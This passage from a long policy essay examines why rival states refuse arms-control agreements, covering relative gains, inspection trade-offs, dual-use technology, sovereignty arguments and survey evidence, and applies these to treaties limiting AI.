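In the doubly stable world, anarchy matters little because states can make themselves safe without frightening others. In the doubly dangerous world, even states that are content with what they have will behave like aggressors. A technology that serves both attack and defense belongs in the table's top row. For example, software that finds flaws in computer networks helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

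States can also try to choose their world by treaty. Once both superpowers could destroy each other's cities, a missile shield became the threatening weapon, because a country that could protect its own people might risk striking first. In Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser, a political scientist who developed Jervis's ideas, gives the example of the 1972 treaty that restricted such shields. The treaty was meant to prevent an intensifying arms race that could have tempted either side to attack in a crisis.

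How much a state would suffer from being cheated also matters. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was hard to invade and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side, and by the time it was sure of a threat it might have been too late, so it reacted to every disturbance. Jervis concludes that states able to survive a broken promise can risk trusting others. He adds that splitting a large bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, since each betrayal then does little harm.

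Other researchers dispute how far this argument holds. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it, and he finds that the record from 1871 to 1990 supports this. He allows that the intensity of competition varies, so he and Jervis may disagree less about any particular treaty than about the general rule. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst at some intermediate balance, rather than when attack is easiest, so a small shift towards defence does not always help them.

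Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose a third state stands outside the agreement worth 5 and 8. If the state gaining 5 compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 4, it comes out ahead and accepts the agreement however high *k* is. If it refused, it would fall behind any two rivals that did cooperate.

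Mosher (2003) objected that states care about percentage gains instead of the size of the gap. A gain of 5 means more to a country with 50 than a gain of 8 does to a country with 800, so the same agreement can seem to favor either country, depending on the measure. Snidal's own result also has an exception when a few states are far more powerful than the rest, because those states then give little weight to outsiders when comparing gains. The United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in AI that it is close to the two-state case, in which concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most.

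In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell modelled states that care only about their own gains but know that a stronger rival may attack them later. These states worry about relative gains when the losses from fighting would be small, but not when they would be large. Suppose that each of two states holds half of something worth 20, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. If they are evenly matched, attacking is worth 10 minus the losses from fighting, which is less than the 10 each already has. If an unequal agreement raises one state's chance of winning to 60%, attacking is worth 12 minus those losses to that state. The unequal agreement therefore endangers the other state only if the stronger one would lose less than 2 by fighting.

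War between states with secure nuclear arsenals would do each far more harm than anything it won could make up for, so on Powell's reasoning the United States and China should be able to tolerate sizeable gaps. The exception is a technology that could let whoever leads in it fight a war with little harm to itself. A country that learned to find its rival's missile submarines, for example, might hope to strike without retaliation. Much of the neo-realist case for refusing limits on AI therefore depends on whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent, which is as much an engineering question as a political one.

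Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994) goes furthest, accepting that states must look after themselves but denying that this favours competition. Competing is risky too, since a state can lose an arms race or frighten its rival into attacking. A state that relies on itself should compare those risks with the risk that a partner will cheat, and cooperate when competing is the greater danger. It also has reason to want its rival to feel safe, because a frightened rival is more likely to attack. An agreement that improves the rival's security can thus be good for the state even if the rival's security improves more, as long as the state can still defend itself. A state can also give evidence of peaceful aims by doing something that an aggressor would be reluctant to do, such as buying weapons that are useful only for defence.

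These replies refute the general claim that anarchy leaves states no choice but to compete, but two leading rivals still have good reason to refuse cooperation, with or without national feeling, when either could turn a lead into victory and neither would detect cheating in time. Even in milder conditions, nobody will enforce a treaty for them, so each side must keep wanting to obey it. But anarchy cannot justify refusing an agreement that both sides can check and that leaves neither ahead, when racing is more dangerous than the remaining risk of being cheated. A government that refuses in that case has miscalculated or has some other motive.

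### National rivalry inside *k*

Grieco lists a history of hostility among the factors that raise *k*, and national feeling could affect *k* through it. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that the United States would find five North Korean nuclear weapons more threatening than 500 British ones. If *k* depended only on what a rival could do with its gains, it would be higher for Britain than for North Korea.

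Jervis describes how France and Britain disagreed between the wars about how menacing Germany was. After Hitler's rise, each welcomed increases in the other's arms, which amounts to a negative *k*, a possibility Grieco had ruled out. Jervis also quotes a French spokesman who said in 1930 that security included "the maintenance of the world's respect". A government that thinks this way treats pride as part of security and any gap in a rival's favour as a loss.

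Mearsheimer notes that Britain and France had been West Germany's allies for almost 45 years when Germany reunified, yet both immediately began to worry about its power. He takes this as proof that fear between states never becomes trivial, even among allies. It could equally show that memories of two wars made Britain and France more sensitive to gains by Germany in particular.

Neo-realists can answer that anarchy creates the hostility. According to Foreign Affairs, Glaser and Andrew Kydd have each explored how competition driven by the security dilemma can lead states to see greed in adversaries who have other motives. On this view, the arms race produces national hatred, and removing the hatred would achieve little while the race continued. This is probably part of what happens, but it is less convincing for hostilities that predate the weapons or that rise and fall while the weapons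 stay the same.

If researchers infer *k* from a state's behaviour, they can fit the formula to anything, because a refusal shows that *k* was high and the high *k* then explains the refusal. Lieshout makes a related point about utilities, which he calls postulates without empirical content of their own, since a state might value prestige as well as weapons. To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate *k* before the decision, from how easily the technology converts into military power, how much a war would cost and how many serious rivals the state has. Experiments can also measure how much people mind a gap when no security is at stake. National feeling might explain any remaining sensitivity.

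The leader of a race is a poor test case for whether states reject limits out of concern for relative gains, because pride in being first would also make it reject them. Suppose a mutual race would give the leader 1.5 and the follower 0.5, while equal limits would give each 3. If *k* is the weight a state gives to relative gains, the leader values the race at 1.5 + *k* and rejects the limits when *k* is above 1.5. The follower values the race at 0.5 − *k*, so concern for relative gains only makes the limits more attractive to it.

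Neo-realists would therefore struggle to explain a refusal by the follower. The refusal would be the strongest evidence against their theory if the limits held the leader to the follower's level and the follower could verify compliance without exposing its own defences to spies. The neo-realist prediction would have failed if the same country had been willing to sign a few years earlier and only its government's view of the nation had changed since.

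## The case that verification, not national feeling, is the obstacle

A state that is keeping an agreement can usually prove it by letting its rival inspect, although neo-realists treat fear of cheating as a permanent feature of anarchy. If the rival can detect a violation at once and respond, it does not need trust, and it hardly matters whether the government it is watching is peaceful, greedy or intensely patriotic. Yet states rarely allow such inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because an inspector who sees enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help plan an attack.

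### The least monitoring that works and the most that is safe

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Coe and Vaynman regard arms races as waste that rivals could in principle avoid. If both sides can foresee how a race would change the balance between them, they can agree to that outcome in advance and save the money. Even a government that insists on military superiority should prefer to get it for less. Concern about relative gains is therefore not enough to explain an arms race, since an agreement could produce the same gap.

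In their model, state A wants to stop state B from building new weapons. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their dispute or acts against B at some loss to itself, such as by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in weapons. The investment may take several rounds to succeed, and A may detect it before then. Under a deal, B does not build the weapons and A rewards it with better offers, which stop if A catches B cheating.

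A deal has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B does not try it, and A must not learn so much about B that it would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Call the lowest probability of detection that deters B *L*, and the highest that is still safe for B *H*. If A's own spies and satellites already reach *L*, B does not have to admit anyone. Otherwise a deal is possible only if

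*L* ≤ *H*

A one-round simplification with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Two rivals, A and B, have 10 to divide. An arms race would waste 4 and leave each with 3, while a deal would give each 5. If B cheats undetected, it gets 8, but if A catches it, they race and B gets 3. If A detects cheating with probability *d*, B can expect 8(1 − *d*) + 3*d*, or 8 − 5*d*, from cheating. B therefore complies only if *d* is at least 0.6, so *L* is 0.6 in this example.

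Suppose that monitoring also raises what A could get by turning on B, from 3 to 3 + *sd*, where *s* measures how much inspectors learn about B's other secrets. A keeps the deal as long as this is no more than 5, and B is deterred only if *d* is at least 0.6. When *s* is 2.5, A keeps the deal up to *d* = 0.8, so any level from 0.6 to 0.8 works. When *s* is 5, A keeps it only up to *d* = 0.4, so no level works. Dividing the 10 differently doesn't help in this case, because B will comply only for a share of at least 8 − 5*d*, and A will give up at most 7 − 5*d*, which is 1 too little at any *d*. The two states therefore race and get 3 each, although both would prefer 5.

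If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, *s* would be zero and a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this result "remarkably counterintuitive", but it holds because, with perfect monitoring, a broken deal leaves both sides no worse off militarily than if they had never made one. On this account, neither distrust nor the speed at which a cheat could build a weapon is enough to explain an arms race.

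The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* adds that, without a deal, state B shuts monitors out even when everybody knows it is arming, because openness would only help state A fight it. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a forbidden weapon.

Several factors affect *L* and *H*. A state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring, and so does one that would gain a great deal from the new weapon. Capping an experienced nuclear power at a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less when both sides have many. What inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is near the site. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few and often civilian, but a state could assemble a warhead at any one of many military bases and pass off the work as testing conventional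 explosives. A ban on assembling warheads would therefore require inspections of military bases, where governments least want inspectors.

In the worked example's stag hunt, this exposure is part of the penalty *n* for restraint. Unlike wounded pride, it depends on what inspectors can see, and engineers may be able to reduce it without changing how anyone feels about their country.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

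Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three settings whose arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. (They show that the trade-off arose in all three, which is a weaker claim than that it caused all this spending.)

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted intrusive inspections because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work from American intelligence. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the weapons without learning how to reach him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing this danger. American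 leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspections had carried no such risk. That is probably too strong, since they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The inspections also threatened Saddam Hussein's rule more than Iraq's defences, so "security" here means something narrower than neo-realists usually mean by it.

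Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to count, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly. France insisted on inspections, which had worked reasonably well in defeated Germany. The Admiralty objected in 1932 that inspectors would find some British war stocks at "a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

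The Cold War offers the best comparisons because the same two rivals first failed to agree and later succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, but the Soviets rejected the inspections it called for, which American officials also privately disliked. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which capped missile launchers and relied on satellites for verification. The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count silos but could not reliably count the missiles themselves.

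Satellites were not enough to verify limits on the intermediate-range missiles that the two sides began discussing in the early 1980s, because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers. The Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspections of their own factories on those terms. One problem was that a Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in 1987, with inspections far more intrusive than Moscow had accepted before.

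This is good evidence that better instruments like the scanner can save a deal, but the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. If researchers call the trade-off mild whenever governments come to see it as mild, they risk circular reasoning, because they would be explaining an agreement by the decision to make it.

### Which technologies are hardest to check

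Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why some technologies suffer more from this trade-off than others. Nearly all military technology has civilian relatives, so they look at two more specific properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might pick up. They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases:

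| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. A "dead zone" for treaties |

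Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to control by agreement to among the hardest. Early ones did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident they could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit. The two superpowers banned such weapons in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and repair satellites, so they could also sabotage them. Armed forces and companies also depended on satellites for many purposes. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

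Worsening relations do not fully explain these failures. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments had signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles that June. It is hard to see why national pride would have blocked one agreement but not the other.

The classification has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe credit the missile treaties of the 1970s partly to missiles becoming easier to tell from space rockets, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two changes came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a treaty in the dead zone, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because nobody could verify it. If both a missing treaty and a flawed one support the theory, it is hard to refute.

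Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. A military AI system may look like a civilian one from outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Armies and companies are likely to use AI in so many other systems that this access could reveal far more than the treaty covered. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how other states use AI instead of what AI they possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. A response would be of little use if the damage were the loss of human control.

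Their forecast is mainly about treaties that would restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. A treaty against superintelligence would restrict the most capable systems whoever owned them, so inspectors would not have to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. They could concentrate on how much computing power developers used, and for what kind of training. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The drawback is losing the benefits of the civilian versions. Inspectors in data centres could still learn trade secrets or come across military work, so this approach eases the problem of recognising a violation more than the problem of exposure.

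### Why upheaval can help

Technology changes slowly, but governments sometimes sign agreements they rejected a few years earlier. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman attributes many of these reversals to political upheaval, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests. Upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. She argues that this uncertainty makes arms control more likely, whereas most political scientists expect it to cause conflict.

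Rivals who expect each other to cheat don't sign treaties. Suppose a closely monitored treaty would be worth 3 to a state if its rival were sincere and −2 if its rival cheated. A government that is 90% sure of cheating values the treaty at −1.5. If a new leader takes over the rival state and the government becomes only 50% sure, the treaty is worth 0.5. The government still doesn't trust its rival, and it signs only because intensive monitoring limits the damage from being wrong. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In her main example, the INF Treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise made Washington less certain of Soviet intentions, and Ronald Reagan's troubles at home made Moscow less certain of American intentions.

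The other path, "hedging", begins with states that have been restraining themselves informally. When upheaval makes them less sure of each other, they write the arrangement down and add light measures such as reports or advance notice of tests.

This brings domestic politics back into the explanation, which is a difficulty because a new leader may change national feeling as well as uncertainty, as Gorbachev did. Agreements signed by leaders with a nationalist reputation are more revealing. Vaynman includes the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, which Vajpayee signed nine months after his nuclear tests. If pride and enmity led him to test, they did not stop him from signing, although the agreement involved no inspectors and so required him to set aside little of either.

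Politics can also end an agreement that states know how to verify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 (IGCC, *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold*, 2026). The two countries had inspected each other's forces under it for years, so it probably did not end for lack of workable verification methods.

### When "security" may mean pride

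Officials who dislike foreign inspectors for other reasons can say they are protecting military secrets, and sometimes they give both kinds of reason. In a 1959 disarmament proposal, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the Soviet Union warned that inspections might harm national security and might also become "a kind of foreign patronage". A 1963 paper prepared for the US arms control agency ranked fear of revealing military targets first among Moscow's motives for resisting inspection, followed by a "fundamental objection" to any rival authority on Soviet territory. This was an American assessment of Soviet thinking, but it suggests that even analysts who believed the secrecy problem was real did not think it fully explained Soviet resistance.

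Officials may also resist inspection to avoid embarrassment. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, told the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weak and disorganised state of Soviet divisions there. The politicians overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opponents of inspection had mostly wanted to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean failings that threatened particular officials' careers. On that reading, the motive was mostly to protect those careers, not military secrets or national pride.

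They also argue that the trade-off explains much of the domestic opposition to arms control. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, governments could adopt the level of monitoring that the most suspicious hawks demand. That would satisfy hawks who worry about cheating, but not the New Sovereigntists, who object to outside authority however well it works.

The two motives should lead governments to respond differently to changes in the inspection terms. A government that fears for its secrets should accept inspection once a device or procedure protects them, even if foreign inspectors are at the factory gate. If it resents the foreigners' presence, it should prefer remote sensors or monitoring by its own staff, even if these reveal just as much information. Moscow's acceptance of the X-ray scanner suggests that secrecy was the main concern, though Gorbachev's arrival could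 also explain it.

The places where a government refuses inspection can also help explain why it refuses. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam's palaces and at sites belonging to his security office. Pride could explain the obstruction at the palaces, which were symbols of the state as well as places where he slept, but it does not so easily explain the obstruction at the security office's sites. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, which suggests that it did not object to inspection as such. But Soviet bases there were not on Soviet soil, so even a government attached to its sovereignty could have accepted those inspections.

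Private records are better evidence than speeches. The British papers of 1932 and 1933 were secret, and ministers had little reason to invent a worry about empty stores when talking to each other. Public offers are less reliable because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting to gain a moral advantage when the Soviets refused. A count of refusals would therefore make the Soviets look uniquely attached to secrecy or sovereignty, even though the United States had similar reservations.

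The view that verification is the obstacle would be in serious trouble if rivals regularly rejected limits that each could check from outside, or with an instrument that revealed nothing else. Coe and Vaynman's model rules out such refusals, since it implies that a deal should always exist when monitoring is both sufficient and harmless. One awkward example is Japan, which abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s, when battleships were no easier to hide than they had been in 1922. Coe and Vaynman mention this case in a footnote and attribute it to political changes.

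## The case for protecting sovereignty

Some opponents of an intrusive treaty would object even if inspectors caught every violation and revealed no secrets, because the citizens of the inspected country could not vote the inspectors' superiors out of office. They would count much of the penalty *n* in the worked example as a real loss and would accept some danger to avoid it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, the critics of world government range from postcolonial radicals to liberals and the far right. Most of their arguments target a world state, but they also matter for narrower treaties, because an international body that can close a laboratory has a small part of a state's power, and critics want to know what would stop that power from growing.

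### Rulers whom citizens can remove

In *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, Rabkin (2005), an American professor of government, starts from the fact that only governments may lawfully imprison or execute people. A constitution settles who may use that power, and elections let citizens dismiss those who misuse it. Rabkin sees no equivalent checks above the state. He accepts treaties in themselves, since a government that makes a treaty can also repudiate it, much as Congress can repeal a law. But he objects to giving an international body the final say over what a country has promised and whether the promise still holds.

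One of his examples is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires members to prohibit propaganda for war. Such a ban would conflict with American free speech law, so the US Senate approved the treaty with a reservation excluding that requirement. The UN committee that monitors the treaty claimed that a country could still be bound by provisions it had excluded. American voters had not chosen the committee's members, and Congress could not overrule them. The committee was claiming new authority, but it could not enforce its opinion.

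Electing the international body might not solve the problem, for a reason the British philosopher David Miller gave in *On Nationality* (1995). Democracy requires people to accept being outvoted and to make sacrifices for strangers. Miller thinks they do so more willingly when a shared nationality leads them to trust the strangers to do the same. A world electorate would lack that trust, so the losers might not accept the result.

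In *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), Yael Tamir, an Israeli philosopher and former education minister, separates the right of individuals to take part in government from the right of a nation to keep its culture alive in public life. A minority in a large democracy may have the first right without the second. She thinks nations can protect their culture without full sovereignty, and she is willing to leave matters such as defence and the environment to regional bodies. On her account, limits on weapons laboratories would threaten little of what makes nationality valuable, because foreign inspectors would not control cultural matters such as what schools teach.

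In *The Need for Nations*, a New Republic review of a book by Rabkin, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why a treaty could not delegate some authority to an international body without creating a new sovereign. He thought the European Union had done this, since its members enforce its law themselves and may leave. Britain later voted to leave in 2016 and left in 2020, so its voters did remove an outside authority, though it took more than three years. On war and peace, however, Nagel reluctantly agreed with Rabkin that there is no sound basis for an authority above states.

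Voters cannot directly dismiss judges or central bankers either, but they can elect a legislature that changes the law those officials work under. One country's legislature cannot rewrite a treaty, so leaving is the surest way for citizens to regain control. Rabkin's argument is therefore strongest against agreements that make leaving impossible.

### Shelter for weaker states

States have the same basic legal rights whatever their size, a principle known as sovereign equality. A small state that could never defeat a large one can at least refuse to sign its treaties. This matters because, as *Problem of World Government* warns, a world "superstate" could turn out to be one state claiming superiority over the rest, which would lead to rival alliances and imperialism.

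A small group of countries and firms already dominates the bodies that set technical standards, according to *Global AI governance essential in a divided world* (Kettemann, 2026). If the United States and China wrote an AI treaty, they might freeze the technology at a level only they had reached and require every other country to admit inspectors. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

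Hobson and Corry argue that appeals to humanity can serve the powerful. Someone has to decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures will protect it, and whoever decides gains something like sovereign power. Past rulers have excluded whole peoples from "humanity" by classing them as savages, and governments have justified wars as a defence of human life. Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain and so can justify endless precautions. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet and policing of people before they act. They fear that a global security elite would extend existing hierarchies in the name of humanity.

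Their warning is about a way of thinking about security, and they do not trace its effects through an actual treaty. Leaders who claim to speak for a nation create the same problem, since they too can define the emergency and choose the measures. The warning applies more to an open-ended duty to keep humanity safe than to a fixed list of banned activities, because a list leaves officials less to decide.

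Legal equality also protects states less than it seems to. Rabkin recalls that Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway tried to stay neutral when war broke out in 1939, and that Germany overran them within a year. All four joined NATO after the war, apparently because they concluded that shared commitments would protect them better than standing alone. Sovereign equality can also protect governments from their own people. Rabkin complains that repressive states such as Sudan and Libya sought seats on the UN Human Rights Commission partly to deflect criticism. And small states have no vote on whether the leading powers race to develop powerful technology, so without a treaty they are still subject to those powers' decisions.

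### Kant's fear of a world state

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought in the 1790s that many separate states were better than one power ruling them all, even at the risk of war. He expected a universal state to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, reconstructs two reasons Kant feared that a world state would become despotic. Kant relied on public argument among citizens to restrain rulers, but a world state would take most decisions so far from people's lives that citizens would stop paying attention. A few intellectuals might keep objecting, but a ruler could ignore them if the public did not care. The ruler of a separate state also needs wealth to keep up with rivals, and Kant believed that trade and industry could not flourish without some freedom at home. A world ruler would have no rivals and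 so less reason to allow that freedom.

Other scholars read Kant differently. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and did not think this made them all despotic.

A person can share this fear without feeling attached to a nation. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, but opposes a world state because people living under a bad one would have nowhere else to go. Waltz worried that resistance to a global tyranny might cause endless civil wars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, disputes the assumption that a world government would become a tyranny.

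Kant favoured a league of free states that would keep the peace without having power over its members, so his argument does not count against treaties in general. But he called a government despotic when the people who make the laws also carry them out. By that standard, an agency that set limits on AI, inspected the laboratories and punished violators would be despotic, even if its members elected its director.

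Rabkin thinks a limited body would not stay limited. An authority that guaranteed peace would soon try to address the causes of war, such as poverty or chauvinism, which would give it a reason to intervene almost anywhere. He points to the United Nations, which now works on matters from endangered ecosystems to tobacco. But in eight decades the UN has not acquired a standing army or the power to tax. Its history is good evidence that international bodies take on new subjects, but not that they grow into tyrannies.

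### Community, loyalty and the power to keep promises

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, doubted that nations could create a world government by agreeing to one. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he compared government to the head of a body and wrote that "it is not possible for a head to create a body". He thought Americans tended to miss this because their country seemed to have begun with a constitution, though the colonies had already become a community by fighting Britain together.

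The world has no common enemy to unite it. Niebuhr thought it was held together only by some shared moral ideals and a fear of anarchy, which moves people less than fear of a particular foe. Since a community with weak bonds needs more force to keep it together, he expected an early world government to sacrifice a good deal of justice to order. This is a serious objection to Einstein's proposal, which asked nations to give up sovereignty before they had much in common.

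Niebuhr thought it unsafe to leave states alone. He called the balance of power "a kind of managed anarchy" and expected it to collapse into anarchy eventually. He wanted the great powers to reach an agreement that also gave smaller states constitutional means to defend their rights. Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, notes that Niebuhr valued the Security Council veto because it let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and blocked action where they did not.

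Niebuhr and several other realists of his generation even saw a world state as a desirable long-term goal, provided that a society beyond the nation grew up with it, as *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* (Scheuerman, 2010) shows. Around 1960, he and the realist Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). Niebuhr's argument is therefore mainly about the order in which the steps toward a world state have to happen.

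National loyalty may also help states keep their promises. A government that has lost control of its territory cannot close an illegal laboratory there, whatever treaties it has signed. Rabkin observes that citizens will risk their lives for compatriots, and doubts they would do the same for humanity in general. On Fang's reading, Kant also thought that love of humanity had to work through love of country, because affection spread over everyone becomes too weak to motivate anyone.

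This argument is a good reason not to weaken states in the hope of making them cooperate, but it does not show that they should refuse to cooperate. A government with loyal citizens and a competent police force can enforce a treaty, but it can also hide a weapons programme or persuade people to endure sanctions. A state needs effective institutions to keep its promises, and national pride is only one source of support for them.

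### Consent and mutual restraint

A state that signs a treaty is using its sovereignty. In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, ruled against Germany for turning a ship carrying munitions to Poland away from the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep open. The court reasoned that the right to make binding agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. Kettemann writes that "Cooperation is an exercise of sovereignty, not its antithesis," applying the same idea to AI, where governments increasingly talk of sovereignty as a matter of national power.

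The canal case also shows a weakness in this reply. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war, so its consent was hardly free. A small country that must accept AI inspections or lose access to advanced chips might feel similarly coerced. Later voters also inherit obligations that an earlier government consented to.

Defenders of sovereignty must also consider the self-rule that people lose without a treaty. Citizens cannot vote out a foreign laboratory whose accident might kill them, or a rival government that has used a decisive lead to dominate their own. In the worked example, these losses would make a mutual race worth less, just as physical danger does. Both sides might then prefer mutual restraint even with a high *n*, though each would still be tempted to race alone.

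The American political scientist Daniel Deudney developed this idea in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that free people have to avoid both anarchy and its opposite, hierarchy, in which one ruler controls everyone. The more harm people can do at a distance, the farther a common system of restraint must extend. A kingdom could once protect its subjects from most distant enemies, but no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Deudney therefore wants states to bind one another without placing a ruler above them all. He adds that nuclear weapons have already damaged self-government within countries, because a single leader may have to decide within minutes whether to use them.

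His historical model is the early United States, whose member states accepted common limits but kept their own militias. Niebuhr's point about the war against Britain applies here, since those states already had a good deal in common. Their union also broke down in civil war in 1861. The precedent is encouraging for mutual restraint, but rivals without that kind of shared history could not easily copy it.

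### Terms that would answer the objections

Some people object to any outside authority, and others only to badly designed authority. Negotiators can do something about the second objection, although each remedy makes the treaty slower or less secure.

| Complaint | Term that would help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens cannot remove the authority | A right to leave after a notice period | A state may leave just when the technology becomes decisive |
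| Strong states write the rules | Decisions need the support of many members as well as the leading powers | A bloc can obstruct urgent action |
| The authority keeps expanding | A closed list of powers, which only national legislatures can extend | Rules may fall behind the technology |
| The same officials make, apply and judge the rules | Separate bodies for each task | Slower responses to cheating |

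A notice period can make leaving an agreement less dangerous. Suppose a state must give 12 months' notice, and that the limits and inspections continue until it leaves. If its rival gives notice one month later, the first state is free to build only one month before the second. Without a notice period, the first state could prepare quietly and start building on the day it left, before its rival had made any plans.

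Voting rules can protect small states as well as large ones. Only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto, but a decision needs nine of 15 votes, so any seven of the ten elected members can block it by withholding support. Negotiators can also list what an organisation may not do, as they did for the World Health Organization in the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

None of this would satisfy people who reject every outside authority. Rabkin accepts treaties that a state can revoke, so he is not quite one of them. But he would probably want each state to judge for itself whether a treaty still bound it, and a rival could hardly rely on such a promise when a few months' lead might be decisive.

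Defenders of sovereignty expect outside authority to gradually weaken self-government. They would be wrong if countries that had lived under intrusive inspection for decades could still change their governments and laws as freely as similar countries that had refused it. The case for refusing inspection would be even weaker if the countries that refused had less control over the dangers they faced.

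## Evidence on whether national feeling changes decisions

To test whether national feeling changes decisions, researchers have to vary something national, such as the name of the other country, while keeping the material stakes the same. They can't do this with a real arms treaty, so much of the evidence comes from surveys about trade, games played for small sums, and chance results in football. The evidence on leaders is more directly relevant to international coordination, but the comparisons are rougher.

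### Trade deals with a rival

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether Americans object to a trade policy because foreigners benefit from it. They surveyed a national sample in October 2013. In December, 2,350 of the same people read about a policy supposedly under consideration. Some read that it would create jobs in the United States and destroy them in the partner country, some read the reverse, and the rest read that both countries would gain jobs.

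Respondents were strongly loyal to their compatriots. Support was 69% higher on average when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them. Only 22% were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain one.

That kind of loyalty does not prevent an agreement that benefits everybody. The more relevant comparison is between the two groups for which America's gain was the same and only the partner's outcome differed. Their average support was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference well within chance. As long as the policy created American jobs, respondents as a group did not mind whether foreigners gained or lost.

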